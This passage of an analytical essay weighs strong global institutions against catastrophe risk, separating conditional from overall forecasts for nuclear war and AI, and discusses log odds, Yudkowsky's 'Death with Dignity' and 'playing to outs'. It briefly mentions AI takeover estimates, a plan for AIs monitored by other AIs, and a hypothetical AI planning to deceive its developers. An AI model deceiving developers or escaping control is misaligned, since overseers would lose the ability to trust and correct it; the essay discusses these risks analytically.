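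A crisis may come anyway, and the system will be ready for whoever is in power. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend civil liberties in an emergency. President Hindenburg did so on the advice of Hitler's government the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, and the Nazis never restored them.

A federal design would divide a global institution's power. The historian Michael Bess, in *Planet in Peril* (2022), favours gradually turning the United Nations into a stronger federal body with separated powers over the coming century. Under a federal system, countries could keep most of their own laws. This would keep many mistakes local and still let people move to escape a bad government. Deudney's plan for nuclear weapons also relies on several authorities checking one another.

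Such a system could act quickly enough against individuals, because police could arrest a suspect at once and a court could review the arrest within days. Making it reliable would be harder, because the central authority would need the power to step in wherever a country's own policing was lax. It would have to be very strong to intervene in a country with nuclear weapons, and a body that strong could also threaten everyone else. A federal constitution does not always stop one group from seizing control. Germany had one in 1933, and the Nazis took over its state governments within weeks.

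A reform that takes a century may also be too slow if the danger is very great.

### Comparing the risks

None of these safeguards removes the risk of tyranny, so the remaining question is how much of it people should accept. Suppose strong institutions leave a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, they have a 20 per cent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny, which makes 19 per cent overall. That is a little more optimistic than Caplan's 25 per cent for a world with one country. Count the badness of a catastrophe as 1 and the badness of permanent tyranny as *t*. If the default has a catastrophe risk of *d* and no risk of tyranny, institutions are worth having when:

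0.05 + 0.19*t* < *d*

If the default risk is 20 per cent, institutions are worth having only if tyranny is less than about 79 per cent as bad as catastrophe (*t* < 0.79). If the default risk is 90 per cent, they are worth having unless tyranny is at least about 4.5 times as bad as catastrophe.

This leaves out a lot. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value *t* must stay below for the institutions to be the better choice.

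| Assumption | Default risk 20% | Default risk 90% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.79 | 4.5 |
| The default also leads to permanent tyranny in 5% of cases without a catastrophe | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Life under the institutions, even without tyranny, is 5% as bad as catastrophe | 0.59 | 4.3 |
| Half the time, the institutions leave the catastrophe risk unchanged but still bring the 20% risk of tyranny | 0.43 | 4.0 |
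| The institutions leave a 15% risk of catastrophe because they cause some themselves | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| The alternative is partial measures that halve the default risk, with a 2% risk of tyranny if there is no catastrophe | 0.29 | 2.2 |

Small changes can reverse the decision when the default risk is 20 per cent, but at 90 per cent the institutions look better in every row unless tyranny is at least twice as bad as catastrophe.

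The institutions could be worse than the danger, depending on what "catastrophe" means. If 15 per cent of people die and the survivors rebuild, a tyranny that never ends might be many times worse. If everyone dies, the two are harder to compare. Both count as existential catastrophes, and Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. But even his thousand-year tyranny might eventually fall, and people could then recover, which would be impossible after extinction.

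Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers like these can make guesses look more precise than they are. They also object to calculations in which a tiny chance of saving an enormous future outweighs everything else. That reasoning could justify almost any surveillance, or almost any resistance to it, since a permanent tyranny would ruin the same future. The table is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for reaching a conclusion.

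The most important omission from the original comparison is partial measures, because few people face a choice between doing nothing and building a world authority. Bostrom suggests starting with particular dangers, for example by tracking important biological materials, checking who buys them and protecting whistleblowers. Even Tabarrok thinks moderately stricter control of the riskiest technologies could be worthwhile. Inspecting missile bases or AI data centres does not require cameras in anyone's home, and defensive technology can sometimes reduce a danger without giving any government more power.

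These measures are also easier to undo if they go wrong. But Bostrom warns that they cover only some dangers and may work only for a while. If the default risk were 90 per cent, halving it would still leave 45 per cent. A sudden discovery might also leave no time to build anything stronger.

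## How estimates of near-certain catastrophe depend on assumptions about institutions

Strong institutions are much easier to justify if the default risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent than if it is 20 per cent. But when an expert puts the risk at 90 per cent, it is often unclear whether the figure assumes that institutions stay roughly as they are (a default-conditional probability) or also allows for the chance that they improve (an overall forecast).

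An overall forecast is a weighted sum over all the ways institutions might develop:

P(catastrophe) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each w is the chance of one institutional future and each r is the risk within it. The futures must not overlap, and their chances must add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe is 95 per cent likely without strong institutions and 20 per cent likely with them. If strong institutions have a 5 per cent chance of arising in time, the overall risk is about 91 per cent. If they have a 50 per cent chance, it is 57.5 per cent. Anyone who accepts these two conditional estimates but puts the overall risk above 90 per cent must therefore give strong institutions less than about a 7 per cent chance of arising in time.

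The answer also depends on how well the institutions would work. The table keeps the default risk at 95 per cent.

| Chance of strong institutions | Overall risk if they leave a 5% risk | If they leave a 20% risk | If they leave an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| 20% | 77% | 80% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 87.5% |

Someone who thinks strong institutions would barely help can put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent while still giving such institutions up to a one in three chance of being established. So two people who both say "over 90 per cent" may have different reasons. One may think governments could solve the problem but won't, while the other expects them to try and fail.

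### What published estimates hold fixed

Toby Ord's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), one in six, assumes that people will recognize the danger and take significant steps to reduce it. Ord thinks the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on with business as usual, and that they could eliminate it if they responded really well.

Ord's figures imply a good deal of optimism about politics. If business as usual and an excellent response were the only possibilities, and an excellent response removed all the risk, he would have to give it an even chance. If it left a 5 per cent risk, he would have to give it about a 59 per cent chance. A more realistic calculation would include many responses in between. *Critical Review of The Precipice* points out that about ten of Ord's roughly seventeen percentage points come from AI, so his forecast depends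 especially on how people respond to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. This leaves open whether anyone will build one, so Scher and colleagues can share their fears and still propose a halt. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence built this way would be 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, but that governments have a 20 per cent chance of preventing anyone from building it. That person should put the risk from present methods at about 79 per cent.

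Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he puts humanity's present chance of survival at around zero because he thinks its response is inadequate in so many ways that fixing any one of them would achieve little. This judgement about how competently people will behave is separate from the book's technical argument. A reader could find that argument convincing and still think governments will do better than he expects.

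Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, separates the two questions more clearly. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to make AI safe:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities.
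- Plan B: the American government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D: there is little support, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create more political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI takes over at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. If the risks under the other plans fall between these figures, the overall risk can be no higher than 75 per cent, even for someone certain that the world is heading for Plan E. Someone who puts the risk of this kind of catastrophe above 90 per cent has to reject Greenblatt's technical judgement as well as any hope about politics.

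The relevant institutions can also be much smaller than a world authority. Plans C and D in Greenblatt's list depend largely on what happens inside one company, and he concludes that most effort should go into improving the outcome in those two situations.

### Forecasts that assume an agreement

Large surveys of AI risk usually ask for an overall figure, so each respondent's answer relies on an unstated political forecast. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects several results. In one tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. The figure from a survey of AI researchers was 10 per cent, with no date specified.

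The very low figures are fairly easy to interpret. A superforecaster who thought AI was 95 per cent likely to cause extinction by default could reach 0.38 per cent only by thinking the default had less than about a half per cent chance of continuing. Superforecasters are much more likely to doubt the danger itself, or to expect it after 2100. Middling figures are more ambiguous. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Someone could reach that number by thinking the risk was 20 per cent whatever governments did, or by thinking it was 95 per cent by default and 5 per cent under strong institutions, with an 83 per cent chance that the institutions arise.

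A few forecasters have given figures that depend explicitly on an agreement. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended course is called Plan A, a label Greenblatt also uses. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists him among its six authors, but the other plan letters in *AI 2040* have different meanings from his. For example, Plan D in *AI 2040* is a race at full speed.

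Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks that AI would more likely than not escape human control in a race. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he would expect roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports 3 to 15 per cent for Plan A and 25 to 50 per cent for the race. Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* reports that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan, which may explain the difference.

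These figures limit how pessimistic a consistent person can be. If catastrophe were certain without Plan A, the overall risk would be about 97 per cent with a 3 per cent chance of adoption, but no more than 83 per cent with a 20 per cent chance. The paper's range for the chance of adoption therefore allows for both near-certain catastrophe and a noticeably lower risk.

### Agreements that might not last

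An estimate of the risk of catastrophe should separately count futures in which governments sign an agreement and later abandon it. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) treats the collapse of an agreement as the main danger of going too slowly. Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, notes that the START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The two governments in the plan might also fail to find about 1.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

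Plan A would therefore stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts. These systems would work on alignment in companies' guarded data centres, monitored by other AIs and humans. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that vast numbers of fast, trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years. The remaining 15 per cent risk covers many ways this could go wrong.

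A failed agreement could even be worse than none. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, discusses the worry that computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, making any later race much faster. According to the review, speed is probably not a major cause of the risk, since people might also have learned more about alignment by then. The plan would address the worry by making progress reversible. The United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

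Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent with no agreement, 15 per cent if an agreement holds, and 70 per cent if it collapses. An agreement with a 30 per cent chance of collapsing would leave a risk of about 32 per cent. Signing it would reduce the risk if the chance of collapse was below about 64 per cent.

### C. P. Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a scientist, made one of the best-known predictions of nuclear disaster in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address to American scientists. He said that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off", and called this a certainty.

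Snow reasoned that plutonium was relatively easy to make, and that a dozen or more states could have nuclear weapons in perhaps six years. If enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. But he considered this certain only if there was no agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and other countries joined in. If the great powers began to restrict their weapons, starting with a test ban, he saw only "a finite risk". He did not say how large that risk was or how likely an agreement was, so his address contains no overall forecast.

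No nuclear weapon went off by accident or in war during the next ten years. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and some of the conventional explosives in the bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. China tested its first bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years, but the several other new nuclear powers he expected did not appear in that time.

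The world only partly met Snow's condition for safety. Governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but it allowed tests underground, and the superpowers' arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years. This outcome fell between Snow's two alternatives, and he had no estimate for it.

Snow's prediction for the default was probably wrong too, although nobody can know what would have happened in the 1960s without the treaty. If enough states keep bombs for long enough, some may well explode eventually, but that doesn't mean it would happen within ten years. For an explosion to be 99 per cent likely in that time, the annual chance would have to be about 37 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, which would still be terrifying, the chance over ten years is only 40 per cent. Snow gave no evidence for an annual chance anywhere near 37 per cent.

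He wanted to persuade scientists to support an agreement, and an estimate of the risk if things continued by default is relevant to that choice. But by calling catastrophe certain without an agreement, he made any agreement look better than none, however dangerous its terms.

### Estimates of Cold War risk

People who took part in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it had been. *CMC at 60* (Hellman, 2022) collects their estimates. Douglas Dillon, one of President Kennedy's advisers, said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even".

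Kennedy and Bundy may have disagreed partly because they were estimating different things, since a war between the superpowers need not have become nuclear. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) takes Kennedy's figure as the chance of nuclear war and averages it with Bundy's to get a starting estimate of 21.3 per cent. If Kennedy meant any war between the superpowers, and only half of such wars would have become nuclear, the same method would give a starting estimate of about 11 per cent.

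Lundgren then supposes that nuclear war would first have required a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that such a provocation would have had a 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. No invasion took place, which is some evidence that one was less likely than it had seemed, so he lowers his estimate for the crisis from 21.3 to 11.5 per cent. He assumes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as this one, and puts the risk from crises over the whole period at 14.3 per cent.

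Lundgren also estimates a 34.9 per cent chance that a false alarm or accident would have caused a nuclear war. Much of that estimate comes from one night in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors without hard evidence that the alarm was false. Lundgren counts the incident as a real mistake by the Soviet system that Petrov happened to correct. Without this incident, the estimate falls to 14.6 per cent.

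Crises and accidents together give a 44.3 per cent risk of nuclear war over 44 years, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Lundgren's total for 66 years, which also includes conventional wars that might have turned nuclear and the years outside the Cold War, is above 50 per cent.

Other writers think the danger of nuclear war was very small. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make a major war between their owners extremely unlikely, because even reckless leaders can see that they would lose everything. John Mueller, also a political scientist, thought the bomb made little difference because the superpowers were already unlikely to fight. Both remembered the Second World War and did not want another.

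Waltz and Mueller both expected peace, but on different assumptions. A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons could make war more likely if Waltz was right, but would matter little if Mueller was. Snow thought failing to restrict the weapons would lead to disaster. The three disagree about which institutional future is dangerous as well as how great the danger is, and averaging their estimates would hide that.

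Published estimates of the annual risk vary even more. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* lists a range of 0.0001 to 7 per cent from a 2013 study. Hellman argues that even a crude estimate can help, though such uncertainty would make forecasts useless for some purposes. A risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable, but at 1 per cent a year a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war.

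### What survival shows

Survival is strong evidence against a confident prediction of disaster, but weak evidence for choosing between more moderate ones. Suppose someone in 1945 thought two experts equally likely to be right, one who put the chance of a nuclear war during the Cold War at 99 per cent and another who put it at 1 per cent. By the end of the Cold War, that person should have been 99 per cent confident in the second expert. If the first expert had said 45 per cent, the person's confidence in the second should have risen only from 50 to 64 per cent, because the first expert would also have thought avoiding one slightly more likely than not.

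Lundgren already counted the absence of nuclear war as evidence when he estimated the risk at 44.3 per cent, so it is not a reason to lower his figure. The figure is an estimate of the risk people ran, and avoiding disaster at a 44 per cent risk is not very surprising.

A constant high risk is also easier to rule out than a brief one. At 7 per cent a year, there would have been a 99 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in 70 years, so the risk cannot plausibly have been that high every year, but it could have been far higher in October 1962.

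The main limitation is that survival is evidence only about the risk under the institutions the world had. During the Cold War, these included secure deterrents, a test ban, a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and eventually the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Peace under those conditions is only weak evidence against the claim that the risk would have been 95 per cent without them. Since nobody has yet built superintelligence, survival so far is almost no evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what would happen if somebody did.

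### Mistakes in combining the figures

The simplest mistake in reading these estimates is to ignore the conditions attached to them. In the documentary *Nuclear Tipping Point*, Henry Kissinger said that if nothing fundamental changed, the use of nuclear weapons in some ten-year period was "very possible". An article from the Federation of American Scientists treats this as equivalent to a risk of about 10 per cent a year, or 65 per cent over ten years. Kissinger gave no number, and something fundamental could have changed. In an online discussion of AI, one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement gave a 98 per cent chance of extinction or loss of control if the major laboratories carried on roughly as they had so far. The reader thought the best hope was that enough political will to stop them would suddenly appear, so the 98 per cent was not quite a forecast of what would happen.

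The opposite mistake is to count a good response twice. Ord's estimate of one in six already allows for a good response, so it should not be lowered on the grounds that governments will surely act. In the example at the start, someone who gives strong institutions an even chance would put the overall risk at 57.5 per cent. If the institutions arise, the risk falls to 20 per cent, a drop of 37.5 points. Subtracting the full 75-point difference between the futures with and without strong institutions would give a risk of minus 17.5 per cent.

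In an update to his book, Ord distinguishes between reducing a risk and learning that it was always smaller than it looked. Climate policies have reduced the risk from climate change by lowering emissions. Scientists have also found evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared. In the weighted sum of the risks in each possible future, better policy makes the safer futures more likely, while the new evidence lowers the estimated risk in every future, including the one where governments do nothing.

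Political and technical success are also linked, because strong institutions can give researchers more time. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of strong institutions and a 30 per cent chance that researchers learn how to make a technology safe. If the two were independent, both would happen 9 per cent of the time. But if researchers succeed in 70 per cent of the futures with strong institutions and 13 per cent of the others, their overall chance is still about 30 per cent, while both happen 21 per cent of the time.

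This link more than doubles the chance of survival if both successes are needed. If either would be enough, the link lowers the chance from 51 to about 39 per cent, because the two successes now tend to occur in the same futures. The link could also be negative, since researchers who seemed to be making good progress might persuade governments that no agreement was necessary.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also understate the chance of survival when the steps depend on the same thing. A pessimist might list seven things that have to go right and give each a 70 per cent chance, which multiplies to about an 8 per cent chance of survival. But all seven may depend on how competent governments and companies turn out to be. If there is an even chance of a competent world, where each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one, where each goes right 45 per cent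 of the time, each step still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all seven go right is about 35 per cent.

Optimists can make the same error by listing many things that must go wrong before a disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying a series of probabilities, but he correctly made each one conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Estimating conditional probabilities well is hard because people have to imagine a world in which five alarming things have already happened and then judge how likely the sixth is.

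Bates points out in *Dissolving AI Risk* that when a disaster requires a chain of steps, one very unlikely step makes the whole disaster unlikely, so most possible worlds may have a lower risk than the average. Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance. The risk is then 1 per cent in a quarter of cases, 9 per cent in half of them and 81 per cent in the remaining quarter. It is below 10 per cent in three cases out of four, but someone who doesn't know which case is real should still put it at 25 per cent.

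### The pessimist's reply

A pessimist can accept all this arithmetic and still put the risk of catastrophe above 90 per cent. States have dealt with nuclear weapons for eighty years, but strong global governance has never existed. A forecaster should therefore give it a very low probability, and small errors in that probability hardly change the overall risk. In the original example, raising the chance of strong institutions from zero to 5 per cent lowers the overall risk only from 95 to 91 per cent.

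*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay whose argument does not depend on AI, offers an explanation for why such institutions are rare. It imagines excellent and widely accepted evidence that a monster in the Pacific will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people coordinate and spend a large but affordable amount to stop it. The essay predicts that people would almost certainly fail to do so. Leaders who spent money on stopping the monster would fall behind those who spent it on growth, weapons or popular programmes, and would gradually lose the power to act. Competition would reward preparation only if disasters were frequent, and mild enough for the prepared to survive and do better than everyone else.

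This is a good reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail, although the essay says its model could easily be wrong in its full form. It is a less persuasive argument against a binding agreement, since nobody falls behind if everyone has to comply. Competition can make an agreement attractive to whoever is losing. Alexander expects China might accept Plan A partly because it is behind in AI, and an enforced tie would be better than second place.

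The small weight given to strong global governance is also hard to estimate. One rough method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divides the first by the second. None of the three attempts at collective security that followed great wars produced strong global governance, so the rule gives the next attempt a 20 per cent chance, and the overall risk in the example is 80 per cent. If every failed disarmament conference also counts and there have been thirty attempts, the chance is about 3 per cent and the risk is 93 per cent. Both estimates draw on the same history, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an attempt.

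The pessimist's weakest assumption is that the world must choose between the present order and very strong institutions. Suppose partial measures, such as strict national regulation or a limited agreement between a few states, would reduce the risk from 95 to 60 per cent. If partial measures have a 35 per cent chance of being adopted and strong institutions have a 5 per cent chance, the overall risk is 79 per cent. To keep the estimate above 90 per cent, the pessimist would have to give partial measures less than about a 4 per cent chance, or show that they would reduce the risk by much less.

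## What follows for effort when survival looks nearly hopeless

Trying to improve a 1 per cent chance of survival can be worthwhile if other people make improvements of the same size. Doubling the odds once raises the chance to only about 2 per cent, which may make the effort seem pointless, but six doublings raise it to about 39 per cent.

### Log odds and the success curve

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so a 1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

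log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Doubling the odds always adds one unit, called a bit, to their base-2 logarithm. The increase in percentage points depends on the starting odds.

| Doublings | Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Points added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 4% | 2 |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 4 |
| 4 | 16 to 99 | 14% | 6 |
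| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% | 11 |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% | 15 |

If the odds of success are even, doubling them raises the chance from 50 to about 67 per cent. The graph of the chance of success against log odds, which Yudkowsky calls the "logistic success curve", is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The same very small increase in log odds adds about 25 times as many percentage points at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent.

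MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains the idea through a dialogue. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to trade goods in poor countries, and its head has no interest in security. She hopes expert advice could raise the chance of a secure product from zero to 10 per cent. Coral, the expert, replies that the odds against it are more like a million to one, and that a few polite suggestions might cut them to 200,000 to one. That would make success five times as likely, but Amber would need more than seven such improvements to reach 10 per cent. Coral would gladly help a project that started at 15 per cent, but she advises Amber to give up on this one.

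Amber could invest in another company, but people who want civilization to survive can't switch to another civilization. They can still abandon a hopeless plan for a better one.

The curve is also an assumption. It would be right if, for example, research had to reach some unknown standard, and people's uncertainty about that standard followed a logistic distribution, which is similar to a normal one. Equal improvements in research would then add equal amounts to the log odds. Howes points out that statisticians use log odds mostly because the mathematics is convenient, which doesn't guarantee that the world behaves this way.

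### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, and that people find it hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which they could achieve. He measured dignity in log odds, so a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would earn one bit of dignity, however small the chance remained.

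Suppose a researcher finds signs that an AI system is planning to deceive its developers, and the company carries on anyway. In an essay dated April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky argues that humanity then dies with more dignity than if nobody had looked. The date and a closing passage let readers treat the essay as a joke, but he had said similar things on other days.

For Yudkowsky, dying with dignity did not mean accepting defeat, since giving up would not improve the odds. But he said he had worked hardest, to the point of some burnout, when he put the chance of survival at around 50 per cent, and that he was now trying a little less hard. So even his effort depended partly on how many percentage points were at stake.

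Measuring progress in log odds makes it easier for optimists and pessimists to discuss the value of the same work. Suppose a discovery triples the odds of survival. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent should lower it to 12.5 per cent, while someone who put it at 99 per cent should lower it to about 97 per cent. They can agree about how good the discovery is even though it changes one forecast by 17.5 percentage points and the other by about 2.

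It also gives fairer credit when several people contribute. Suppose six projects could each double the odds of survival, starting from 1 to 99. The sixth adds one percentage point to the chance of survival if the other five fail, but 15 if they all succeed. On average, it adds 5.6 points if each of the others has an even chance of succeeding, and about 1.5 if each has only a 10 per cent chance.

However, someone who expects all this should not put the chance of survival at 1 per cent. If each of the six projects has an even chance of success, the chance of survival is already about 10 per cent. The pessimist therefore needs to know whether the 1 per cent is a conditional estimate or an overall forecast.

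### Why probability still decides

The main objection to counting in log odds is that an action's expected value depends on probability. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is worth twice as much as raising it by one, whether that chance starts near zero or near 50%.

Choosing actions by the probability of survival or by its log odds often leads to the same decision, because whatever raises the overall probability also raises its log odds. The two measures can disagree when people average log odds over possible outcomes. Suppose one policy is certain to give a 2 per cent chance of survival. Another is equally likely to give 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent, which averages 2.75 per cent. The second policy's average log odds are equivalent to a chance of only 1.6 per cent, so someone who maximized average log odds would choose the first policy and make catastrophe more likely.

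The same person might also have a reason to avoid learning how likely survival is. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5 per cent. Finding out which leaves the average chance at 2.75 per cent but lowers the average log odds. It would be absurd to stay ignorant for this reason, since the information might help people choose better projects.

A defender of log odds can compare them to a sensible gambler's rules. A gambler who repeatedly staked everything on a 55 per cent chance of doubling her money would have a 0.25 per cent chance of having any money left after ten bets. She should bet only a fraction each time so that she can make later bets. Similarly, people who expect many chances to improve the odds of survival should make modest improvements and avoid ruining their position. This is a good rule for deciding what to do next, but the goal is still the highest probability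 of survival.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with much of Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name, which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose two of the 40 cards left in a player's deck are outs, and cautious play would only delay her defeat. She should play so that she wins if she draws an out, while remembering that her next card has a 95 per cent chance of being something else.

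For someone worried about AI, playing to outs might mean looking for a promising approach to alignment, recruiting talented researchers, or finding a form of governance that gives everybody more time. Ladish thinks that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen in time.

Yudkowsky had already warned about a bad version of this reasoning, in which a person invents a clever scheme, admits that it will probably fail, and then acts as though it will work because everybody is doomed otherwise. People who do this rarely stop at one unlikely assumption. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions that each have a 30 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.24 per cent. Meanwhile, they have stopped preparing for the other ways things might turn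 out.

It is reasonable for people to work on something that matters only in an unlikely future if they multiply its benefit by that future's probability. Otherwise, they will overestimate the value of the work. It also matters whether survival depends on that future. If nobody could survive without an international agreement, everyone who wants to survive has reason to prepare for one. But if a company might also solve the problem alone, relying on an agreement means ignoring another possible way to survive.

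Several readers objected that a card player can count her outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways civilization might survive. An apparent out may not be real, and the known outs may be a small share of the total. One reader added that an out could be the next few turns going better than expected, in which case a player should make generally sound moves and avoid sacrificing everything for one card. Another feared that a hundred people playing to different outs would get in one another's way.

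Ladish replied that someone who doesn't know a way to win will probably lose, and that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody finds an out and plays to it. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things that outs might require. His answer largely meets the objection, because it favours work that would be useful in many futures. Methods for verifying an AI agreement, for example, could help with a complete halt, a limit on training or an exchange of safety tests.

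### Desperate acts

People who expect to lose almost everything may think they have little left to lose. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 per cent, and a reckless scheme has a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a world that would otherwise be lost and a 5 per cent chance of ruining one that would otherwise survive. On these invented figures, the scheme raises the chance of survival by about 0.05 percentage points.

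But the person may be too pessimistic. If the real chance of survival were 20 per cent, the same scheme would lower it by about 0.9 percentage points. So even someone who is 90 per cent sure that the chance is 1 per cent, and gives a 10 per cent probability to its being 20 per cent, should reject the scheme, because on average it makes survival less likely.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is probably also too high. Yudkowsky argues that in a field as new and difficult as AI alignment, plans that look like they might work almost never do, and that people attached to a desperate scheme are especially bad at listening to objections. If many people consider such schemes, whoever overestimates one the most is likely to carry it out, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

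Yudkowsky also rejects lying to keep people calm or to raise money. If well-meaning people lie whenever the stakes seem high enough, others have no reason to believe them when a real opportunity appears. This matters especially for strong institutions, which depend on governments believing what experts and inspectors report.

A reader of Ladish's essay pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a slogan could do more harm than good even if it drove only a few people to extremes. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That is some comfort with today's weapons but very little with a black-ball technology, since "moderately easy bio-doom" would require much less competence.

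None of this rules out force by a legitimate authority. When a government closes an illegal laboratory under a published treaty, other people have had a chance to find mistakes in the plan and challenge the decision, which they don't get when someone acts alone and in secret.

### How institutions change the return on other work

Suppose survival needs both adequate institutions and a technical solution. If the institutions have a 5 per cent chance of arising, a technical solution has a 20 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the chance of survival is 1 per cent. Raising the chance of adequate institutions by ten points, to 15 per cent, would raise the chance of survival to 3 per cent, while the same increase for a technical solution, to 30 per cent, would raise it to only 1.5 per cent.

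The technical work achieves less because it usually goes unused. A researcher may find the right method when nobody has the authority to make developers use it. The ten-point improvement in institutions would be the better choice even if it took almost four times as much effort.

If either success is enough, the ranking changes. The chance of survival then starts at 24 per cent, because catastrophe requires both to fail. Raising the chance of institutional success by ten points adds 8 points to the chance of survival, while raising the chance of technical success by ten points adds 9.5.

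| Improvement | Added survival if both are needed | Added survival if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more points on institutions | 2 points | 8 points |
| Ten more points on the technical solution | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Doubling the odds of adequate institutions | 0.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Doubling the odds of a technical solution | 0.7 points | 12.7 points |

Adding ten points may be much harder from 5 per cent than from 20, so the last two rows show what happens if the same effort doubles the odds of either. In that case, institutions have only a small advantage when both are needed, and technical work is far ahead when either is enough.

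Bostrom's scenarios differ in how much survival depends on institutions. With easy nukes, there may be no technical solution, so survival depends almost entirely on institutions. With a pathogen, good air filters might prevent an epidemic even if the police fail, which is closer to a case where either institutions or technology would be enough. In the MIRI team's plan for AI, a halt gives researchers time, but someone still has to solve alignment before the halt can safely end.

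Institutions can also make technical success more likely. Suppose a technical solution is both necessary and sufficient for survival, and has a 60 per cent chance of success with adequate institutions and an 18 per cent chance without them. Raising the chance of adequate institutions by 10 percentage points then adds about 4 points to the chance of survival. Raising the chance of technical success by 10 points, with or without those institutions, adds the full 10. But if adequate institutions have only a 5 per cent chance of existing, research that works only under them adds almost nothing.

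In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to prioritize policy and communications over technical research, which had been its main work for most of its history. This change makes sense for people who think both conditions are necessary and the political one is weaker. It makes less sense for people who expect an AI company to solve the problem with little help from governments.

### Aiming at futures where work can help

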